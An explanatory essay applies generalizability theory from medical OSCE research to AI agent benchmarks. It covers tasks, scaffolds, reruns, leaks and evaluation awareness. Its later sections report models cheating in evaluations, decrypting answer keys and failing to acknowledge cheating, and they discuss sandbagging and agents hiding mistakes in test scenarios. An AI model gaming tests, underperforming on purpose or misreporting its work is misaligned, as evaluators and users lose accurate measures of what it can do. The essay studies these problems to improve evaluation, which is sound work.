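Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, question whether the effect is real. A station measures skill much less precisely than a ruler measures length, so a student's scores would vary even if the student's skill never changed. They argue that psychologists have drawn conclusions about how doctors reason from what may be measurement error.

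Measurement error could hide a fairly strong general skill. Suppose students repeated a station with no memory of it, and their two scores correlated at only 0.4. Scores on two different stations that tested exactly the same skill would then also correlate at 0.4. If the observed correlation between stations were 0.2, the correlation between the underlying skills would be 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

There is also direct evidence of a general skill. Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, rejects the idea that reasoning ability is a trait people carry from problem to problem, but accepts that some people are better diagnosticians than others. He compares diagnosis with reading. In one study using 11 reading tests, 56% of good readers did poorly on at least one test and 58% of poor readers did very well on at least one, although the good readers were still better on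 average.

Statistical models of medical students' grades across clinical rotations also fit best when they include both a general ability and knowledge specific to each subject. In one clinical skills examination, factors specific to a station's content explained 43% to 54% of the variation in scores, while skills that carried over between stations explained 13% to 16%. A single station is therefore a poor measure of a student's general skill.

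### The same case in a different setting

A doctor may also do worse on a familiar case because of something other than its medical content, an effect researchers call *context specificity*. In *Understanding context specificity*, Konopasky, Artino and colleagues (2020) showed 39 internal medicine doctors a video of a patient with unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. Some doctors saw a version without distractions. In the other version, the symptoms and findings were the same, but the patient told the story in a roundabout way and suggested a wrong diagnosis. Doctors averaged 77% on questions about the case after the first version and 55% after the second. The distractions affected more experienced doctors as well.

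In a diabetes case, the patient spoke limited English and questioned the doctor's credentials, but these distractions made no significant difference. The study can't show whether this was because of the disease, the type of distraction or the small number of doctors. It shows that the setting can lower average scores, but not whether it changes who does best, because different doctors watched each version.

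Agents can be sensitive to their setting too. For example, the agent that Seshadri and colleagues tested did better or worse depending on which model simulated the customer.

### A general factor across AI benchmarks

On benchmarks, AI models appear much more consistent across tasks than doctors. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed results for more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, science questions and following instructions. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One general factor explained much of the overlap between benchmarks, and it rose strongly with model size.

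The models also had strengths and weaknesses that general ability didn't explain. Models with signs of instruction training did better on the instruction-following benchmark than their general ability would predict, but worse on MuSR, a benchmark of less formal reasoning. Other differences between the models may have contributed to this pattern.

Success on one task can be a poor predictor of success on the next, even when there is a strong general factor. A benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions. If results on any two questions had a correlation of only 0.05, average scores on two sets of 1,000 such questions would still have a correlation of about 0.98, because the effects of individual questions mostly cancel out.

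The benchmarks also consisted of fixed questions, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, and one bad step can ruin the whole task. Two agents with the same general ability might fail at different points, so the results aren't enough to determine how consistent agents are across similar tasks.

### How comparing weak and strong models inflates correlations

Elstein's doctors had all been through medical school. People with no medical training would have failed nearly every case, so including them would have sharply raised the correlation between cases without making the doctors' results any more consistent.

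The same thing happens when researchers compare very weak models with very strong ones. Suppose a model's score on a task depends on its general ability plus a strength or weakness specific to that task. If these are unrelated, and both tasks have the same amount of task-specific variation, the correlation between them is

r = G² / (G² + T²)

where G is the standard deviation of general ability among the models and T is the standard deviation of the task-specific part. In a mixed group with G = 15 points and T = 10 points, the correlation is 225/325, or 0.69. Among a few leading models with G = 4 and the same T, it is 16/116, or 0.14. The tasks are the same in both cases, but the second group has much less variation in general ability.

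The correlations among doctors and the general factor among models therefore come from very different groups. Hardy and colleagues' models varied widely in size, and size correlated strongly with general ability. A company choosing an agent usually compares a few good models of similar ability, so differences in their scores on a single task may mostly reflect task-specific strengths.

Hardy and colleagues found that rankings were least stable at the top. When they ranked models by the general factor instead of the original leaderboard score, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group. Close competition may partly explain this, but some developers may also have tuned their models for these benchmarks.

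### Testing whether an agent is consistent

Agent testers can rerun a task from a fresh start, so they can separate case specificity from measurement error more easily than medical examiners can. If they ran two agents 20 times on each of 30 refund tasks, for example, the changes they should make to the test would depend on the pattern of results.

| Pattern in the results | Likely cause | What to add |
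|---|---|---|
| Each agent passes about half its runs on every task | Chance variation between runs | More runs |
| Each agent reliably passes some tasks that the other reliably fails | Task-specific strengths | More tasks |
| Both agents reliably pass and fail the same tasks | Differences in difficulty | More tasks, in the same mix of difficulty as real work |
| Results change with the simulated customer | Sensitivity to context | More kinds of customer |

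Differences in task difficulty matter more when measuring how often an agent succeeds than when ranking doctors. A case that every doctor finds hard can still rank them correctly, but an airline that tests an agent on unusually easy tasks will overestimate how often it succeeds. For one pair of emergencies in the study by Sinz and colleagues, the average teamwork score was 3.2 out of 9 in the first and 5.9 in the second. Someone who saw only the first would have had a very different impression of the same doctors from someone who saw only the second.

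### Count scenarios, not prompts

Safety testers sometimes write one scenario and reword it hundreds of times, which takes little effort. The prompts may all test the same situation, much as the airline's first 100 cancellation tasks covered only five situations. The result may then be less precise than the number of prompts suggests.

Suppose testers want to know whether an agent hides its mistakes. In their scenario, the agent has deleted a client's file and a manager asks for a progress report. They write 500 versions with different names, companies and phrasing, and the agent hides the mistake in 1% of runs. The usual margin of error is less than one percentage point, but it applies only to this scenario, so the testers still don't know whether the agent would hide a mistaken bank transfer.

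Suppose there are 50 situations in which the agent could hide a mistake. It hides one in 60% of runs in five of them and in 1% of runs in the other 45, an average of 6.9%. If testers choose situations at random and always use 500 prompts in total, their chance of including at least one of the five situations with the 60% rate depends on how many situations they choose.

| Scenarios | Prompts per scenario | Chance of including a bad situation |
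|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10% |
| 10 | 50 | 69% |
| 20 | 25 | 93% |

With one scenario, the testers have a 90% chance of reporting a rate of about 1%, and more rewording wouldn't help. Twenty scenarios will probably include a bad situation, and 25 prompts are plenty to reveal a rate of 60%.

A new scenario should change something that might affect the agent's behavior, such as the kind of mistake, who would be harmed, what the agent could gain by hiding it, or how likely someone is to find out. Changing the manager's name usually doesn't count. Testers can't always tell in advance which changes matter, as Konopasky and colleagues' angina and diabetes cases show, but they can check by comparing results within and between scenarios. If rewording one scenario changes the results as much as switching to another, wording and context need more attention too.

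One scenario can show that an agent sometimes hides mistakes, if the testers have read the transcripts and ruled out a grading error. But it can't show how often the agent hides them in other scenarios, or that it never does. Testers should report the number of scenarios, the number of prompts in each, and the result for each scenario. An overall rate of 7% could mean that the agent hides about 7% of its mistakes in every situation, or that it hides most of them in a few situations and almost none in the rest. In the second case, a company could keep the agent out of those few situations, but only if the report identifies them.

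## Calculating how many tasks, scaffolds and runs are needed

One case gives little information about a doctor, so testers need to know how many cases are enough. They can work this out from scores they already have, using *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. They first do a *generalizability study*, which splits the variation in scores into parts, such as differences between candidates and in station difficulty. They then do a *decision study*, which uses those parts to predict how reliable the examination would be with more stations or some other change.

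In *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, Bloch and Norman (2012) call differences between candidates "signal" and everything else that affects scores "noise". They also explain why the stations must be treated as a sample. A school that always tests the same ten common conditions learns only whether candidates can handle those ten. To draw conclusions about a wider range of skills, it has to estimate how much the results would change with a different ten.

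### From a table of scores to a reliability

Suppose three candidates take the same four stations, each scored out of 10.

| | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 | Station 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Cara | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Ana is 1 point better than average and Station 1 is 2 points easier than average, so she should score 9 there. She scored 10, which leaves 1 point unexplained. Squaring the unexplained part of each of the 12 scores and adding the squares gives 6. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 gives an error variance of 1.

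The candidates' averages of 7, 6 and 5 also have a variance of 1, but part of that is luck. An error variance of 1, averaged over four stations, adds 1/4 to the variance of the averages. The variance that comes from real differences between candidates is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and

reliability = candidate variance / (candidate variance + error variance / number of stations)

= 0.75 / (0.75 + 1/4) = 0.75

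The reliability would be 0.43 with one station and 0.90 with twelve. Station difficulty doesn't appear in the formula because all the candidates took the same four stations. A real study would need far more than three candidates.

### The Mexican examination

Trejo-Mejía and colleagues published these components for the 18-station OSCE in Mexico City. The variance between students was 17.652. The error variance was 187.374, which combines case specificity with all other unexplained error, because each student did each station once in front of one examiner. For a single station,

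17.652 / (17.652 + 187.374) = 0.09

and for all 18,

17.652 / (17.652 + 187.374/18) = 0.63

To reach 0.80, the school would need about 43 six-minute stations, which would take over four hours. Reaching 0.90 would take about 96 stations and more than nine hours.

Trejo-Mejía and colleagues report a reliability of 0.93, which does not follow from this formula. They give the typical error in a student's score as 1.16 points. Their variance components produce that figure only if the error variance is divided by about 139, as if each student had taken 139 stations. Dividing by 18 gives a typical error of 3.2 points. They also predict a reliability of 0.94 with 22 stations, but the formula gives 0.67.

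Another paper by the same team supports the lower figure. *Level of clinical competence in seven cohorts of medical students* (Martínez-González, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) reports generalizability coefficients from 0.81 to 0.93 for this OSCE in the years 2009 to 2015. It also reports Cronbach's alpha, an older statistic that equals the simple formula when all candidates take the same stations. Alpha ranges from only 0.50 to 0.64, and it was 0.64 in 2011, the one year when the generalizability coefficient was 0.93.

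Park and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend a reliability of at least 0.90 for certification, 0.80 to 0.89 for end-of-course examinations in medical school, and 0.70 to 0.79 for lower-stakes assessments. Under these guidelines, the school could use the scores for certification if their reliability were 0.93, but a reliability of 0.63 would be too low for any of these uses.

### Why a shorter examination can look more reliable

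A figure of 0.63 is quite ordinary. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, collected 188 alpha values from 39 studies and found an overall alpha across stations of 0.66. Examinations with more stations, or more examiners per station, tended to do better. A school can calculate how much longer its own examination would have to be:

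stations needed = current stations × [target × (1 − current reliability)] / [current reliability × (1 − target)]

An examination with a reliability of 0.66 would have to be about twice as long to reach 0.80.

Brannick and colleagues found a higher alpha, 0.78, across the checklist items within a station. A school shouldn't report that number as the reliability of its examination, because the items at a station share one patient, one case and usually one examiner. Communication scores were more consistent than clinical scores within stations but less consistent across them. This may be because an examiner who likes a candidate's manner gives high marks on every communication item.

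A newer review seems to contradict the advice to add stations. In *Impact of station number and duration time per station on the reliability*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2025) pooled 26 alpha values from 23 studies, ranging from 0.43 to 0.93. The best pooled result, 0.88, came from examinations with 5 to 10 stations of less than ten minutes each. They suggest that this design is likely to give good reliability.

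But these were different examinations, taken by different students. Suppose School A has 8 stations and students of very mixed ability, with a variance of 60, while School B has 18 stations and the Mexican students' variance of 17.652. Both have the Mexican error variance. School A's reliability is 0.72 and School B's is 0.63, even though School A's examination is shorter. If School A also used 18 stations, its reliability would rise to 0.85. Comparing the two schools therefore doesn't show how changing the number of stations would affect reliability at either one. Schools with few stations may also differ in how they write checklists or train examiners, and 26 values are too few to separate these causes.

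A fairer method is to project every examination to the same length before comparing reliability. Möltner, Lehmann and colleagues (2020), in *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors*, did this for a four-station practice OSCE in Heidelberg, where older students acted as examiners. Its reliability was 0.647, which looks low beside examinations with 10 or 13 stations. Projected to ten stations, its reliability would be 0.82, higher than three of the six surgery and internal medicine examinations they compared it with and lower than the other three.

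The length of each station matters as well as the number. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* cites a surgical OSCE that needed 38 stations and three hours to exceed a reliability of 0.8, and suggests eight stations over four hours as an alternative. Longer stations let examiners see more of how a candidate handles each case, but each extra case then adds more testing time.

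A school in that position could choose between designs in Park and colleagues' decision study. On the first day of the Korean OSCE, eight stations with 24 checklist items each would give a reliability of 0.73. Nine stations with 18 items each would give the same reliability with 162 items in total instead of 192. However, the organizers estimated that adding two stations would require another 32 physicians and 8 standardized patients.

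### Adding scaffolds to the formula

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its tasks, so the calculation needs another source of error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a later paper led by the same researcher as *AI Cartography*, work this out for rankings of models:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

The letters stand for:

- M, the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds
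- MT, the variance from models being better at some tasks than others
- MS, the variance from models working better with some scaffolds than others
- R, the leftover variance
- t and s, the number of tasks and the number of scaffolds.

Each run either passes or fails, so Hardy and colleagues measure all of these in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. On that scale, statisticians fix the leftover variance at π²/3, or about 3.29.

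In an invented case, let M = 1, MT = 1, MS = 0.5 and R = 3.29. Fifty tasks and two scaffolds give

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100) = 0.77

Nearly all of the error comes from the term 0.5/2, and adding tasks can't reduce it.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 17 | 102 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 150 | 300 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.90 |
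| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 |

Tripling the tasks raises the reliability by 0.02, while tripling the scaffolds raises it by 0.13 for the same number of runs. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability can't exceed M / (M + MS/2), or 0.80. The table leaves out the work of setting up each scaffold, which may cost more than the runs. The extra scaffolds also have to be ones that people would use, since a badly built one would add irrelevant differences.

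An airline that wants to buy a complete agent can do a different calculation. It doesn't need to know which model is best across scaffolds, only which combination of model and scaffold works best. For that claim, differences between scaffolds are part of the signal:

system reliability = (M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + R)/t)

S is the variance between scaffolds, and ST is the variance from scaffolds suiting some tasks better than others. If S = 0.5 and ST = 1, fifty tasks give a reliability of 0.95 for ranking complete agents, compared with 0.77 for ranking models from the same runs.

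### What 22 benchmarks show

Hardy and colleagues applied these formulas to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents run by a Princeton research group. HAL had 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, using 13 scaffolds and 54 models (counting one model at two reasoning settings as two). They also checked their result on pooling benchmarks against a second collection, Harbor Index, which brought the total to 22 benchmarks.

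Across the nine HAL benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models alone.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published research | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
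| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The airline benchmark, which has only 50 tasks, would gain the most from unlimited tasks, but less than 0.10. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks and would gain almost nothing.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Changing the scaffold often changed which tasks the models solved without raising the overall score. A company that tries a new scaffold and sees the same pass rate should therefore check whether the agent now fails for different customers.

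These estimates are rough, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between scaffolds could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran with both scaffolds. That is too few to tell whether changing the scaffold reorders the models, so the USACO result depends heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions. The typical HAL benchmark also paired a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and two similar scaffolds might agree much more.

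Closely matched models are hard to rank on any benchmark, so low reliability doesn't prove that a benchmark is badly made. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating reliability as the group of competing models changes.

### Pooling benchmarks

A ranking meant to cover many kinds of work has one more source of error, because some models do better on some benchmarks than others. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

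Their published estimates show where the gain comes from. In rounded figures, the variance is 0.61 between models, 0.27 from models suiting particular benchmarks, 0.13 from models suiting particular scaffolds, and 0.30 from models suiting particular combinations of benchmark and scaffold. With one benchmark, one scaffold and so many tasks that task error disappears, the reliability is

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47

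With nine benchmarks, the second and fourth parts average out:

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27/9 + 0.13 + 0.30/9) = 0.76

Most of the remaining error comes from the scaffold. Running all nine benchmarks with a second scaffold would raise the reliability to about 0.85, although the estimate of scaffold error behind that figure is very uncertain.

Pooling can also save money. The full set of HAL evaluations cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that using about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and reach a reliability of 0.71. That is at the low end of the guidelines' range for evaluations where little depends on the result. In a separate check, they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, 500 times over. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and the top model was the same 83% of the time. Some of this agreement was guaranteed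 because the sampled tasks were also part of the full set.

Four other benchmarks provide a more independent test. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the part of their performance that persisted across benchmarks and scaffolds. This ranking agreed better with results on the four benchmarks than a ranking by plain average score (0.79 against 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). The advantage appeared on all four, but each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and chance could explain the advantage on any one benchmark.

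None of this helps an airline that only wants an agent for airline work. The airline wants to know if a model is unusually good at handling bookings, but pooling treats that strength as noise.

### Ranking candidates and measuring them

All these formulas concern rankings. A school that has to decide whether a student is good enough, or a company with a safety threshold, needs the score itself to be dependable. An easy set of stations would now make every student look better, so the formula for *absolute reliability* counts difficulty as error. For models, it is

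absolute reliability = M / (M + (T + MT)/t + (S + MS)/s + (ST + R)/(t × s))

where T is the variance in task difficulty. With T = 6, the invented comparison with 50 tasks and two scaffolds falls from 0.77 to 0.59.

Medical examinations show the same drop. In Heidelberg, the reliability of the four stations was 0.647 for ranking and 0.525 for absolute scores. Trejo-Mejía and colleagues report 0.83 for absolute scores, but they left out every source of error that involves the student, including case specificity. The reliability is about 0.46 when those sources are included and each student takes one version of the examination at one site.

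On HAL, absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability for all nine benchmarks and close to zero for several. Hardy and colleagues conclude that none of these benchmarks can support reliable absolute scores for models. The advice about adding tasks is also different for absolute scores, because task difficulty accounts for about a third of all the variation in HAL results, and testing more tasks is the way to average it out.

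However, reliability can mislead a company that uses a threshold. If four models would each pass exactly 80% of all possible tasks, the variance between them is zero, and so is the reliability, no matter how precisely the company measures each one. Four models are also too few to estimate the variance among models of that kind well. Even if the company knew the four models' true abilities, that variance could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate.

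The *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the other candidates. For an agent that passes a share p of n different tasks, with one run each, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

An agent that passes 80% of 50 tasks has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so its true pass rate could plausibly be 11 points higher or lower. Reducing that margin to 3 points would require about 680 tasks. Both estimates assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work and that the scaffold stays the same.

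### New tasks or repeated runs

Writing 680 tasks is expensive, and rerunning 50 tasks many times is cheap. But reruns reduce only the luck within each task. If V is the variance in an agent's true pass rate from task to task, W is the average variance between runs of the same task, and k is the number of runs per task, then

standard error = √(V/n + W/(n × k))

Suppose an agent always passes 60% of tasks and passes the other 40% half the time, for an average of 80%. Then V is 0.06 and W is 0.10.

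| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 points |

Running 500 tasks once each gives about half the standard error of running 50 tasks ten times each. After ten runs per task, more reruns would barely reduce the error. A company that treated the 500 runs on 50 tasks as 500 separate tasks would report a standard error of 1.8 points when the real one is 3.7.

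Reruns do answer a question that new tasks can't, which is whether the agent would do the same thing again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this with a score for *outcome consistency*:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs the agent passes on one task. A task counts as 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and as 0 if the agent passes it half the time. Three agents can each pass 80% of runs and still behave very differently.

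| Agent | Consistency | Chance of passing a random task three times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes 80% of tasks, always fails the rest | 1.00 | 80% |
| Always passes 60%, passes the rest half the time | 0.60 | 65% |
| Passes every task 80% of the time | 0.36 | 51% |

An airline could use the first agent safely if it could identify the tasks the agent fails and send them to staff. It can't do that with the third agent, which might fail any customer. Consistency has to be read together with the pass rate, because an agent that fails every task also has a consistency of 1.

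The measure also overstates agents' consistency when testers use few runs. With one run per task, every agent scores a perfect 1, because p can only be 0 or 1. With three runs, an agent that passes every task half the time scores 0.33 on average, although its true consistency is 0. Testers should therefore compare agents only when each has had the same number of runs per task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed the measure, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Their combined score covers consistency, how well agents cope with faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than this score. They use "reliability" to describe the agent's behavior, whereas in generalizability theory it describes the scores. Testers can measure an erratic agent's pass rate very precisely, but with only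 ten tasks their estimate can be poor even for a perfectly consistent agent.

HAL can't show how much of its leftover variance comes from agents being inconsistent, because hardly any of its combinations of model, scaffold and task have more than one run. Testers can avoid this gap with relatively few extra runs. Suppose the company runs 500 tasks once and then reruns a random 50 of them nine more times each, for 950 runs in total. The 500 tasks give a precise pass rate, and the 50 show how often the agent's result on the same task changes between runs.

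## Controlling test conditions, leaks and awareness of being tested

More tasks and runs average out luck, but they can't remove an error that shifts every score in the same direction. If the answers have leaked, or candidates behave differently because they know they are being tested, a longer test only measures the wrong thing more precisely. Medical educators have studied both problems.

### What doctors can do and what they actually do

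In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, the medical educator George Miller (1990) divided clinical competence into four levels. A doctor *knows* the facts, *knows how* to use them, *shows how* in front of an examiner, and *does* it with patients. A student might ask the patient at an asthma station about cigarettes and still forget to ask on a busy ward. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, reserves the top level for what happens in normal practice, so an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) reaches only the third. According to *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021), Miller promoted simulation for the third level, and the fourth was still largely unexplored.

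In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) compared the top two levels in the same doctors. They asked all 442 general practitioners in the Dutch province of Limburg to accept visits from standardized patients, and 137 agreed. Over four months, 39 of these doctors each saw four such patients during normal hours, one each for a tension headache, acute diarrhea, shoulder pain and a diabetes checkup. The doctors knew these patients would come, but not when or with what complaint. They detected none of the standardized patients in 156 visits.

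Five months later, 34 of the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different people. This time they knew it was a test. The researchers told them to do their best and put them under no time pressure. In both settings the patients recorded what the doctor did, using national standards that divide actions into obligatory, optional and superfluous.

| Average per doctor, all four cases | Normal practice | Announced test |
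|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (out of 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Optional actions (out of 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors did about 50% more in the test, but 11 of the 27 extra actions were unnecessary. Total scores in the two settings had a correlation of −0.04, so doctors who did more in the test did not tend to do more in practice.

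With only 34 doctors, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3, and Rethans and colleagues acknowledge that four cases per doctor are too few to generalize from. A low score in actual practice doesn't always mean poor care. The doctors completed only 34% of the obligatory actions for diabetes, but explained that they would normally spread that work over several visits.

Rethans and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between test and practice for a score that divides the share of obligatory actions by consultation length. They concluded that test results can predict practice once time is taken into account. But consultation length alone had a correlation of 0.49, and the share of obligatory actions barely differed between doctors in the test. The 0.45 may mostly reflect that doctors who are slow in the test are also slow in practice.

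The right conditions therefore depend on the claim being tested. Testers need something like the announced test, with plenty of time and encouragement, to find out whether a model can attack a network. If they want to know whether an agent usually hides its mistakes, they need something like the unannounced patient.

### How medical schools handle leaked stations

Large medical schools often need several days to examine everyone, so early candidates can tell later ones what to expect. Some schools quarantine early candidates to prevent this. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016) checked whether Cambridge, which didn't quarantine candidates, needed to. In *Order effects in high stakes undergraduate examinations*, they compared early and late candidates in 2,331 examinations over five years, with identical stations each day.

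Pass rates did not differ detectably by starting day, but 97% of candidates passed, so a real difference would have been hard to see. Average scores were 1.8 percentage points higher on the second day of the pediatrics examination and about the same across days in the other two. Differences within single years were larger but went in both directions. In the final-year examination, the odds of passing a station were twice as high on the second day as on the first in 2010, and half as high in 2012. A leak should help later candidates, so differences that reverse like this more likely come from something else, such as the examiners. Burt and colleagues concluded that schools probably don't need quarantine.

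One reason is that hearing about a station doesn't give a student time to learn the skill. Leaked marking schemes are a more serious problem. Burt and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who got leaked checklists or coaching for three of six stations scored about 7% higher than the others.

Comparing averages can also miss a leak that helps only a few students. Examiners can find such leaks more directly by changing the correct answer. If today's patient has the same complaint as yesterday's but a different disease, a student who gives yesterday's diagnosis without asking the right questions has probably heard about the station.

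*Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination* (Spanke, Raus and colleagues, 2019) describes a whole examination built this way in Greifswald, Germany. The team had noticed that students examined later worked faster and acted on facts they had never asked about. They announced five complaints four weeks ahead, such as chest pain and fatigue, and wrote two or three scenarios for each. The examiner picked one at random just before each student entered. A student could know that the patient would have chest pain, but not whether the cause was the heart, the chest wall or acid reflux.

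These parallel versions weren't equally hard. Average grades differed by up to 0.4 on a five-point scale, and students did worst when the chest pain came from the heart. But the choice of scenario explained only 4% to 9% of the variation in grades at a station, while the choice of examiner explained 20% to 50%. Spanke and colleagues thought students took fuller histories as a result, but they did not measure this.

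Other schools rotate whole sets of stations. The French school in *Impact of hospital internships on success* gave its morning and afternoon groups different stations that tested similar skills, and balanced their difficulty. Licensing boards also use legal rules. The Medical Council of Canada's *Exam security* terms, for example, define a security breach, and candidates have to accept them before they can sit an examination.

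### Leaks and other errors in agent scores

Agent evaluations have similar leaks, as well as some problems that medical students rarely cause.

| Problem | Effect on the score | Common sign | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data | Too high | Scores fall on new tasks of the same kind | Write new tasks and keep them private |
| Solutions found online during the test | Too high | The agent opens a page with the answer | Restrict web access and check the logs |
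| Scoring loopholes | Too high | The agent passes without doing the work | Read the runs, fix the task and rerun it |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Scores rise with more time or a better scaffold | Increase the effort until scores level off |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | The agent fails easy tasks but passes harder ones | Compare related tasks and retrain the model |

OpenAI found that tasks from SWE-bench Verified had appeared in models' training data. Testers can look for this problem by comparing a model's results on tasks published before and after its training data ends, much as Burt and colleagues compared days. The newer tasks may be harder, so it helps to test an older model on both sets. Suppose a new model passes 80% of the older tasks and 65% of the newer ones, while a model trained before either set existed passes 50% and 45%. Difficulty probably explains about 5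 points of the new model's 15-point drop, and leaked tasks may explain the other 10 or so.

Benchmark builders often put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can recognize the files and exclude them from training. This works only if developers filter out files that contain the string, and it fails when someone copies a task without it.

A model can also learn how a test works without seeing its tasks, as a coached student does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that models that know how safety evaluations are designed may behave more safely in them. Keeping the tasks private wouldn't remove this advantage if their format were familiar.

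BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. Its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model may find them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Whether looking something up counts as cheating depends on the claim the score is meant to support. An airline would be happy for its agent to look up a baggage rule. But finding the answer key to BrowseComp is little evidence that a model can find information nobody has compiled for it. Evaluators can publish the score with and without runs in which the model found the answer key, so readers can see how much those runs change it.

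*Scoring loopholes.* The UK institute AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to attack a simulated system, within set rules, to find a hidden piece of text. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included searching for solutions online and probing the evaluation software for the answer. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, more capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that training methods matter as well as ability.

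AISI used a language model to search the runs for cheating, and treats its counts as minimums because this monitor can miss cases. Asking the models about their behavior was not a good substitute, because they often failed to acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results.

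Evaluators also have to decide how to score the cheating they catch. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs properly, passes 15 through a loophole and fails 25. Its raw score is 75%, but an airline deciding whether to use the agent should go by the 60% it passed properly. In a test of dangerous skills, 60% may understate what the agent can do, because it might have solved some of the 15 tasks properly if the loophole hadn't been there. The best solution is to close the loophole and run those tasks again.

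A setup error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and its attempts to reach AISI's own evaluation systems set off a security alert. Testers can deliberately include a few impossible tasks in a well-isolated environment, because any pass on them must come from a loophole or a grading fault.

*Weak elicitation.* The doctors in Rethans and colleagues' study did 50% more when they had time and instructions to do their best. An agent's score can change even more, as Opus 4.5's did on CORE-Bench. Testers can look for weak elicitation by raising the budget in steps. If an agent passes 30% of tasks with one hour each, 45% with two and 58% with four, its score is still rising and the test hasn't measured the agent's limit. If it passes 30%, 33% and 33%, extra time has stopped helping, but a better scaffold still might.

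Trying many scaffolds and reporting the best score can also overstate the pass rate. If ten scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points above the true pass rate on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

Medical students rarely want to fail, so examiners have little experience with deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence that they had tried to do so spontaneously. These findings date from December 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

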